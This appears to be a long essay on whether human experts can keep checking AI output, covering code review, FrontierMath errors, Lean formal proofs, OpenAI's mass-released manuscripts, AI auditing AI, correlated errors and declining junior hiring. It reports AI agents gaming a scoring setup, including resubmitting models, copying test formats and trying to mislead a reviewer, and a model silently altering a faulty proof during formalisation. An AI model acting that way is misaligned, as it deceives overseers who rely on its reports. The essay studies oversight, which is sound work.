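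So as AI improves, the person who checks it needs to be better at telling its errors from its correct answers, at least when a missed error is as bad as a false alarm. Often it is much worse. If a missed fault could crash an aircraft and a false alarm wastes an hour, frequent false alarms may be acceptable. The formula also ignores that an overseer who suspects an error can ask for more tests before overruling the AI, which should lower *w*.

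### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies have already had to decide what to do when AI produces more work than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. Developers could use AI tools without limit, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the changes.

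| | Early in the study | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

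If the early percentages apply to the early volume of work, the number of changes with a human comment rose by roughly two thirds overall and a tenth per reviewer, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so each careful review may have covered more code. Reviewers who approved a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, because a sound change may need no comment. But if AI tools had let each reviewer judge twice as much with the same care, the number of changes they commented on would probably have risen by more than a tenth.

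Supporters of AI-assisted checking can point to a slight fall in the share of changes that developers later reversed. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code repository than a new feature. If the missing human reviews had been catching many serious faults, some of those faults should have shown up in these measures. The results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues. They add that such measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written.

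The company was also a favourable place to try the tools, with many new code repositories and no limit on spending. It kept pace by having work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it let some changes through on an AI review alone. Human review did not get faster, since AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. He and his colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and keep a record of the code that people no longer read. Without that record, nobody would know where to look if the automated reviews proved unreliable.

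### The errors in FrontierMath

The mathematics test FrontierMath provides a better case for the optimistic view. It is Epoch's collection of several hundred unpublished problems for measuring AI systems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem before Epoch used it. When the test launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

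That figure turned out to be far too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original problems. According to the change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) page, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

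An AI-assisted review flagged the errors and Epoch relied on people to confirm them, which is how critiques are supposed to work. For a year and a half, readers of the test's results had relied on problems that experts had written and other experts had approved. When a model's answer differed from the official one, Epoch's program marked it wrong, even though it was sometimes right. All the models scored higher on the corrected version, though their ranking stayed similar.

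The 5% and 42% figures are not a direct comparison of human and AI reviewers. The 2024 figure came from a sample of an earlier, smaller collection, and the reviewers may have counted errors differently. By 2026 Epoch could also compare its answers with those of many strong models. Earlier that year it had corrected two of the hardest problems individually, and had found that several models were giving the right answer to a misprinted sample problem.

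It is unclear how much expert time the AI saved in this case. In its May notice, Epoch did not name the models or the people who would confirm the flags, and it did not report hours or false alarms. If the reviewers were specialists in each problem's field, the AI made expert time more productive but did not replace the expertise. If they were generalists who only needed to follow the AI's explanation, the result would support the much stronger claim that AI can replace some specialist expertise.

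### Does the judge still need to be an expert?

Critics object that each of these methods still depends on a person who knows the subject. Somebody must decide whether a critique is right, who won a debate, or whether correct parts make a correct whole. If the pool of such people shrinks, fewer people will be able to use the tools well, even if the tools improve.

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems. After its first round, the Stanford mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said that one lesson was how difficult it can be to check the results, as Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports. The models' proofs sometimes overstated a published result or contained a crucial mistake hidden in a tedious calculation. Abouzaid said that no human who knew what the words meant would make such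 mistakes, so a reader's instincts about where people go wrong may be little help. In the second round, two or three human referees graded the answers to each of the ten problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Finding several qualified referees per problem is feasible for ten problems but would be difficult for thousands.

Supporters can reply that those referees were grading whole answers, and that critiques and splitting are meant to shrink that task. An expert who only has to settle a few disputed steps could cover many more proofs. Supporters can also argue that a less specialised person may be able to settle those steps. When FrontierMath launched, Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, expected that without a true specialist, the only way to solve its problems would be to pair a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with AI and algebra software.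 He was talking about solving problems, but the same pairing might work for checking solutions.

If tools only make experts faster, a profession can shrink but must keep training people to the same standard. The loss of junior work as training would still be a problem, though a smaller one. If tools let less expert people judge equally well, the standard could fall and training would matter much less. FrontierMath offers some support for the first possibility. Khan and colleagues' result supports the second, but only in a setting where the judges could read well and had not seen the text, so the debaters could supply the missing facts. A judge who cannot follow a proof lacks a skill, and quotations from the proof may not make up for that.

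An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would collect work containing serious errors, some natural and some planted, and independently establish the correct verdicts. They would then randomly assign the work to specialists, less expert people with AI help, similar people without it, and the AI alone. The less expert people with AI help would suffice if they caught as many serious errors as the specialists, with no more false alarms. They would also have to do better than the AI alone, since otherwise the human judge would add nothing.

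The test should include many cases in which the AI's advice is wrong, because that is when the judge is needed. It would need about 200 errors per group to reliably detect a difference between catching 90% and catching 80% of them. Researchers would also need to repeat it as models improve, with the AI under review more capable than the AI that helps the judge, because success with today's models alone would be weak evidence about later ones.

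## The argument that AI can do the checking itself

The third position is that AI systems can do most individual checks without people. Its supporters can accept that experts lose skill without practice and that judging difficult work takes expertise, because they expect AI systems to supply that expertise. If they are right, the coverage ratio no longer depends on the number of human experts, and computing power determines how much work gets checked.

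Proponents argue that AI can check more work than people can, for less money. A human auditor looks at a sample of records, while an AI checker can read all of them, at any hour, without getting bored. It only has to be better than the people it replaces, and the errors in FrontierMath showed how much people can miss. AI checkers are also improving quickly, and may soon judge proofs and code better than any person can.

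The strength of this argument depends on how the machine checks the work. The argument is strongest in mathematics, where a program can determine whether a proof is valid by applying fixed rules.

### Machine-checked proof

A person or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows logically from definitions, axioms and theorems that have already passed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the proof either compiles or it doesn't. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a fluent explanation doesn't affect the result, and the check doesn't share the AI's blind spots.

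Letting AI do the checking can save people a lot of reading. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science. The model that found the arguments also wrote a Lean version of each, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That document runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), but a reader who trusts Lean can establish that the theorems are true by examining only the ten formal statements and the definitions they use.

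AI has also made it much quicker to produce the Lean version. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

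A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose the theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. If the Lean version has "at least 1" instead, the kernel will accept a proof of this easier claim. A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about a real number whose square is negative, because no such number exists. A research-level statement may depend on many definitions, and a mistake in any of them can cause either problem.

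There is little evidence on how often such slips occur. Epoch's staff found no errors in the 18 AI-written statements they reviewed, but even if they missed none, the true error rate could still be as high as 15%.

Lean also checks only the Lean proof, which may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1. The expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the faulty proof factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked for a Lean version, the model corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. A reader who saw the Lean proof compile might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

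They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the paper claims to bound a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The mismatch is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper cannot rely on the Lean check as evidence that the step is correct.

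Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general procedure can guarantee a faithful translation from mathematical prose into Lean. They show that the task is harder than determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can do in general. This result covers the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary translations go wrong.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so someone who knows the literature has to. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

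### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

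Lean had checked the main results of 300 out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge. (The lower total probably reflects three withdrawals.) No machine had verified the main results of the other 419.

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it. A faithful Lean version of that argument would have failed to compile, so formal proof should prevent this kind of mistake. OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint reports that the problems included faulty statements and hypotheses as well as faulty proofs.

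Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If an internal audit did find them, and it relied on AI, that would be a small success for AI checking.

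According to Infobae, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs in the manuscripts that Lean has not checked contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some of these manuscripts may also be hard for people to check. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

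Even a Lean proof has not removed the demand for specialists. In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, and published the proof with a Lean version. According to Inc. Russia, three complexity theorists agreed to examine it, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. If the disproof is correct, many papers that relied on the hypothesis need another look, and experts are needed to identify them.

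Formal proof can settle a question only if someone has stated it formally. Even in mathematics, this can be laborious. Epoch AI describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep earlier result. The Lean version had to derive that result from first principles because Lean's library did not yet contain it. Nobody has a formal statement of "this model will not deceive its users" or "this company's security is adequate", so AI checkers have to rely on tests and judgement for questions like these.

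### AI that tests and repairs AI

Developers already use AI to probe other AI systems for bad behaviour. Petri, an open-source tool from 2025, has one model play the user in a multi-turn conversation and try to draw out behaviour such as deception. Another model then scores the transcript. Petri's developers call this auditing, but it is much narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose because it doesn't examine a company's security, records or staff.

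In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents fix the faults as well. They chose ten faults, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. It then saw the other agents' results and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

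The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

If a model rose from 60% to 70% on a test, the method had closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents had to improve the geometric mean of this measure across three to five tests, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. This made it harder to do well by exploiting a weakness in a single test. A method also failed if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

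For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost all the Petri conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so much of the success depended on having several good tests.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They gave each up to eight hours to propose a method and collected 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

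The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The AI score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. Chen and colleagues therefore see the comparison as evidence for dividing the work rather than as a direct contest. People would choose the tests, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

In a harder case, the AI doing the repairs was slightly less capable than the one under repair. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so this result is weaker evidence than the results on tests the agents never saw.

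The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of these attempts became a reported method. In most of the 39, the agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, they produced training data that copied a test's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved each method. However, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed which suspicious attempts were cheating, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that this model recognised. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to escape detection.

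All of this worked because tests for these ten faults already existed. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure, or to faults that nobody has yet discovered. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger lies in hard-to-measure research. Even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work, the agents may produce a convincing safety case with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors can see. The developer would then release the next model, wrongly believing it was safe.

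### AI as a grader

In many AI checks, a model reads some work and gives an opinion without relying on a formal rule or an established test. AI models already grade test answers, approve code and write peer reviews this way.

Companies also use AI graders to measure their own progress. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and said it had used its own models to make the ratings. The figure matters to governments because it bears on how soon AI could develop its own successors. Classifying that much work by hand would take people a long time, but using Claude to rate Claude's contribution creates an obvious conflict of interest.

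A constant bias in the grader cannot explain the rise from February to August. Suppose the grader wrongly credits Claude with leading a fixed share of the work that people led. That share cannot be much above 1%, or February's figure would have been higher. Correcting a 1% error would lower August's 26% only to about 25%. A growing bias could explain the rise, for example if newer models describe their own work more confidently and the grader takes those descriptions at face value. People could test this by classifying a random sample from both months without seeing the AI's ratings.

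A further difficulty is that even an accurate grader can pass a lot of bad work when most of what it sees is bad. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model solved 350 of the 4,000 problems OpenAI posed and produced a plausible but wrong proof for each of the other 3,650. An AI grader that accepted every correct proof and only 2% of the wrong ones would pass 350 correct proofs and 73 wrong ones. About one in six accepted proofs would be wrong, even though the grader judged more than 98% of all 4,000 proofs correctly.

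When two AI systems disagree, somebody has to find out which is right. The mathematician writing for ACS asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results in the October release, and its output described the result as "a serious hallucination". Without a Lean proof, only an expert could tell whether OpenAI's newer model had made a serious mistake or the older GPT-5.6 Sol had wrongly rejected an important theorem.

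### Shared errors

The main objection to using AI to check AI is that the checker may miss the same errors the first AI made. Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an illusion for this reason. In their account, an AI's approval makes output that no person has verified look checked, so confidence rises while hidden errors accumulate.

An AI checker catches fewer errors if it shares blind spots with the system it checks. In an invented example, an AI system makes an error in 100 of every 1,000 pieces of work. If the checker misses a random 10% of those errors, 10 remain. If 60 of the 100 errors fall in shared blind spots, the checker misses all 60 plus 10% of the other 40, so 64 remain.

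| Checks on the work | Errors left per 1,000 pieces | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| An AI checker with independent errors | 10 | 1% |
| An AI checker that shares 60% of the maker's blind spots | 64 | 6.4% |
| The same, plus a second AI checker with the same blind spots | 60 | 6.0% |
| The same, plus a second AI checker with only half of those blind spots | 33 | 3.3% |
| The same, plus a person without the blind spots who catches half the errors | 32 | 3.2% |
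| The same, but the person reads only a tenth of the work | 61 | 6.1% |

(The last four rows each add one checker to the AI checker that leaves 6.4%.)

A second AI checker with the same blind spots as the first removes almost no further errors, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones it can't detect. A person who catches only half of the errors removes far more, despite being much worse than the AI at catching errors outside its blind spots. But the person has to read everything to help this much. A person with time to read only a tenth of the work adds about as little as the second AI checker. Having the AI choose what the person reads wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't flag the errors in its own blind spots.

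Several studies have tried to measure how far models share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that accounts for how often two accurate models agree simply because both are right. It found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after taking those models' accuracy into account, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This challenges the hope that better models will make AI checking safe, because a more capable checker may make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common with the model it is checking.

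Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found a similar pattern. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

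That 60% is not the same quantity as the 60% in the worked example. Kim and colleagues counted only cases in which both models were wrong, whereas the example needs to know how often the checker fails when the maker has. For two models with the same error rate, this is

chance that the checker errs when the maker has = e + ρ × (1 − e),

where e is the error rate and ρ the correlation between their errors. The three leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested in 2026 were wrong about 8% of the time, with an average correlation of 0.56. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a chance of about 60%, with a plausible range from 47% to 71%. In the worked example, the checker misses 64% of the maker's errors, so the example is not far-fetched.

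Still, Hossain's judges were all answering the same question, and checking somebody else's answer is a different task. A checker may spot an error it would have made itself, for example if the finished answer fails a simple test. It may also do worse if the maker's explanation persuades it. The worked example needs a direct measurement of makers and checkers on real work, including errors that experts or later events have confirmed.

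### Making the checker different

The simplest reply from supporters of AI checking is to use a different model. In the worked example, a second AI checker with half of the shared blind spots is almost as useful as the person, and it can read everything. But such a checker is hard to find. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing leading models from different companies, which train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods. A model trained deliberately to find what the others miss might do better.

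Another reply is to replace opinion with formal checks wherever possible. This works for proofs and for software whose requirements people can state exactly. The remaining risk is that the theorem or the requirements are stated incorrectly. If one model writes a program and another from the same family writes its requirements, both texts may contain the same mistake about what the customer needs, and the program will still pass the formal check.

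Checking against real outcomes avoids this problem. Whether a program crashes or a new drug helps patients in a trial doesn't depend on what any model predicted. Where outcomes come quickly and errors do little harm, AI could probably do most of the checking now, because the outcomes would reveal mistakes by both the maker and the checker. However, auditors and evaluators matter most in cases where waiting for the outcome is not an option. For example, a company cannot wait for someone to try to build a weapon to find out whether its model would help.

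Human reviewers can also share a model's misconceptions, since models learn from human writing, or adopt its verdict through automation bias. The worked example assumes that the person's errors are independent of the model's. An organisation that relies on human reviewers would have to test whether this is true of theirs.

### Who certifies the checker

Someone has to measure how many errors an AI checker misses before anyone relies on it. This is fairly easy for Lean because its rules are exact. Different programmers can write proof checkers and compare the results, and Lean's timeline lists a public benchmark for independent checkers that opened in 2026. Anyone can also rerun a published Lean proof, so it matters little that OpenAI's model wrote it. An AI grader's judgment is harder to reproduce, particularly when the work it graded is confidential, as a company's internal research usually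 is.

To find out how accurate an AI checker is, someone has to compare its verdicts with outcomes, planted errors or expert judgement. Planted errors can make the checker look more accurate than it is. If an AI system invents them, they will tend to be errors that AI systems can recognise. In the worked example, the checker catches 36% of the maker's actual errors, but a test that used only errors outside the shared blind spots would show it catching 90%.

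Perhaps the best argument that a shrinking pool of experts would not matter much is that a small group could certify a checker that handles far more work than they could ever read. If experts examine 300 random pieces that the checker approved and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approved pieces are wrong. A sample of 300 is enough whether the checker approved ten thousand pieces or ten million.

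The calculation assumes that the experts miss nothing. If they catch only half of the errors, the same clean sample shows only that fewer than 2% of approved pieces are wrong. Errors in blind spots that the experts share with the AI would not show up. The experts would also have to repeat the work whenever a developer changed the model or used it for a new kind of task. For rare but disastrous errors, the sample becomes impractically large, since showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 approved pieces is wrong would take a clean sample of about 30,000.

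If AI systems surpass every human expert in a field, experts could no longer settle which verdicts are right, and certification would depend on outcomes and formal checks. Catalini and colleagues suggest that whoever certifies an AI's work should also bear the financial loss if it fails, as an insurer does. This would give the certifier a strong reason to look for shared errors. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few past losses from the most serious kinds of AI failure.

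## Are fewer people becoming experts?

All three positions require some human experts, if only to certify the machines that do the checking. Most experts begin in junior jobs, so if automation is reducing the supply of experts, the effect should appear in those jobs long before the profession as a whole shrinks.

### The gap among the youngest workers

The most prominent evidence comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll provider, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

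Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19% gap, meaning that young workers' employment in the exposed groups ended 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

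The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them, so juniors who already had jobs mostly kept the chance to learn at work. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and did not appear where they use it mainly to assist their own work. This is the pattern to expect if the first position is right.

But exposed occupations differ from the rest in other ways, and the gap shrinks when the economists adjust for some of those differences. The next figures compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms whose records go back to 2018.

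| What the comparison allows for | How far employment growth at ages 22–25 fell behind |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The last estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so it is compatible with no effect. How much weight to give it depends on why education matters. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, education is a rival explanation and the smaller figures, which allow for education, are better. If AI is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The economists describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

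### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that much of the research has blamed AI for a decline in hiring beginners that remote work caused. Beginners are harder to supervise remotely and learn more slowly, so firms have less reason to hire them. They cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which sitting near co-workers increased the feedback software engineers received by 18.3%, and the youngest engineers gained most.

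The two explanations, AI and remote work, are hard to separate because the same jobs are exposed to both. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to each, the correlation between the rankings was 0.77. Accountants and software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians are near the bottom.

They used 243 million records of new hires from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025, and measured the share of hires that went to juniors. They first estimated the effect of each kind of exposure separately, and then both together. In the version that compares occupations within states, one standard deviation more exposure (a typical difference between occupations) went with these changes in the junior share:

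| | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.7 points | −1.4 points |
| AI | −1.3 points | −0.4 points |

Most of the apparent effect of AI disappeared once they controlled for remote work, while the effect of remote work barely changed. They also found that firms which advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later hired fewer juniors than similar firms which did not.

Lambert and Schindler may have measured remote work more accurately than AI exposure, though. They took their remote work data from what employers offered in job advertisements, but used a language model to estimate which tasks AI could speed up. A poorly measured cause tends to look weaker than it is. They simulated this problem and concluded that random error in the AI measure was very unlikely to explain their result. But they had no large-scale data on which firms had actually adopted AI, so they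 could not test its effect as directly as that of remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank telling and reception work. The disagreement may come from the data, because Lambert and Schindler's hiring records come mostly from LinkedIn profiles, with seniority inferred from job titles and work history, whereas the payroll study uses age.

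The timing of the decline in junior hiring gives some evidence about its cause. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started it but could have prolonged it. By the payroll measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, so they don't cover the 2026 part of that increase. If remote work is the main cause, the gap should level off once remote work stops spreading, whereas if AI is, the gap should keep widening as the systems improve.

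Remote work and AI may both be reducing junior jobs. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks that a machine could read. In this account, firms reorganised the work for people at home and then found that software could do it.

The cause matters more for the future supply of experts than for the present one. A profession that trains too few people because of remote work will be just as short of experts as one that trains too few because of AI. But Lambert and Schindler think better management can overcome the difficulty of supervising juniors remotely, while displacement by AI might call for more drastic measures, such as wage subsidies.

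### Why unemployment may not rise

Wu (September 2026) finds no spike in unemployment among recent graduates, though we might expect one if young people were losing their route into skilled work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young workers both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weak job market.

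People without degrees also work in exposed jobs, which weakens that inference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same divergence in occupations that employ few graduates, where it extended to workers up to age 30.

Junior hiring could also have fallen a lot without a spike in unemployment. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and becomes a shop manager is still employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't rise. Total employment could similarly have held steady, because more senior hires can offset fewer entry-level ones. In Lambert and Schindler's four countries, entry-level hires were 14–29% below their earlier average and senior hires were 5–21% above it.

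None of these measures predicts how many experts there will be in ten years. Suppose careers in a profession last forty years, and the number of people joining each year, previously steady, falls by 11% and stays at that level. After ten years the profession is only about 3% smaller, because three-quarters of its members joined before the drop. The whole reduction is among people with less than ten years' experience, who will be the senior checkers of the 2040s.

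Even that loss of people might not mean a loss of expertise. For example, a firm might once have hired 100 trainees, of whom 10 became good enough to sign off other people's work, and now hire 80. It may still end up with 10 experts if it can tell in advance who will do well, but otherwise it should expect 8. A field experiment by Pallais (2014), which Lambert and Schindler cite, suggests that employers learn a good deal about inexperienced workers only by hiring them. This makes a loss of experts more likely, though selection probably helps somewhat.

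### Professions that check work for a living

We have much less evidence on the professions that matter most here. The best is on software, but the gap for young workers isn't limited to that field. It hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations. The newest software firms may show where hiring is going. Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning studied nearly 2,900 startups, and Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* reports that entry-level staff made up 19% of the workforce at those built around AI and 30% at the others. The difference fell to about four points after the researchers adjusted for industry and company age. They caution that if AI makes it easier to start companies, the additional firms could make up for each one having fewer junior jobs.

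The ADP payroll findings are well supported in white-collar services, which include law and accounting firms. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs in professional, information and financial services fell behind by 23 points in the ADP data and 21 points in a large government survey. Across the whole economy, the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the survey, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the country as a whole.

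In education, health and public administration, exposed jobs lagged behind others by 7 points in the ADP data but grew faster by 25 points in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weighted its survey may account for some of that difference. In any case, there is no clear sign that young people are losing access to exposed jobs in health care.

These sectors are broad, so a figure for all professional services may be weak evidence about auditors. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) warns against treating the payroll result as a forecast for accounting or investment banking. If juniors work faster, a firm might employ fewer of them, or keep the same number and examine more.

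A study of workers aged 22 to 25 also misses nearly all new lawyers and doctors, because most people in the United States finish law school at about 25 and medical school at 26 or later. The results for ages 26 to 30 are more relevant to them. In the most exposed occupations, workers in this age group fell behind by 5 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a second sample of firms, they fell behind by 7 points, which was statistically significant.

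### Learning from a weaker mentor

The evidence so far concerns how many juniors find work. Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, shows that the next generation could be less skilled even if every junior finds work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* models people who live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice helps an expert with routine work and acquires that expert's level of tacit skill by working alongside them.

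Novices accept lower wages to work for the best experts, but a wage can't fall below zero, and in the model novices have no savings. They can't borrow either, because a lender can't verify or repossess tacit knowledge. Labour is therefore the only thing they can offer in exchange for learning. When a machine can do the routine work better, that labour loses value, and the best experts take on fewer novices.

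In a small example, there are six novices and six experts, whose skill levels are 10, 6, 3 and three lower numbers. Each project needs one expert and three novices, and its value equals the expert's skill level. The two best experts hire all six novices, leaving the other four experts with none. Then a machine takes over part of the routine work, so each project needs only two novices. The two best experts now hire four novices, and the expert with skill 3 hires the other two.

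| | Before the machine | After the machine | After, if an expert can also run two projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices working with the expert of skill 10 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Novices working with the expert of skill 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Novices working with the expert of skill 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Novices in work | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Value of current output | 16 | 19 | 26 |
| Average skill of the next generation | 8.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |

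In the middle column, every novice has a job and output has risen by 19%, so employment and productivity figures would both look healthy. Yet the next generation is about a fifth less skilled than it would have been. The expert with skill 10 had no reason to prevent this, because the machine replaced the lost novice's labour and the expert would not have benefited from the skill the novice would have gained.

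The lag carries over to the next generation because some of the weaker experts go on to teach. The generation after next would have an average skill of 8.7 with the machine, compared with 10 without it. In an example this small, average skill eventually reaches 10 and stops rising in both cases. Ide instead assumes that a few experts are always far better than the rest, so skill can keep rising as people learn from them. Automation can then slow growth permanently.

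The last column shows the opposite case. If automation also saves supervision time, the best expert can run two projects and train four novices. More people then learn from the best, and the next generation is more skilled than it would have been without automation. New technology can also help by creating work that needs novices. Checking AI output might be such work, if experts hire juniors to do it with them.

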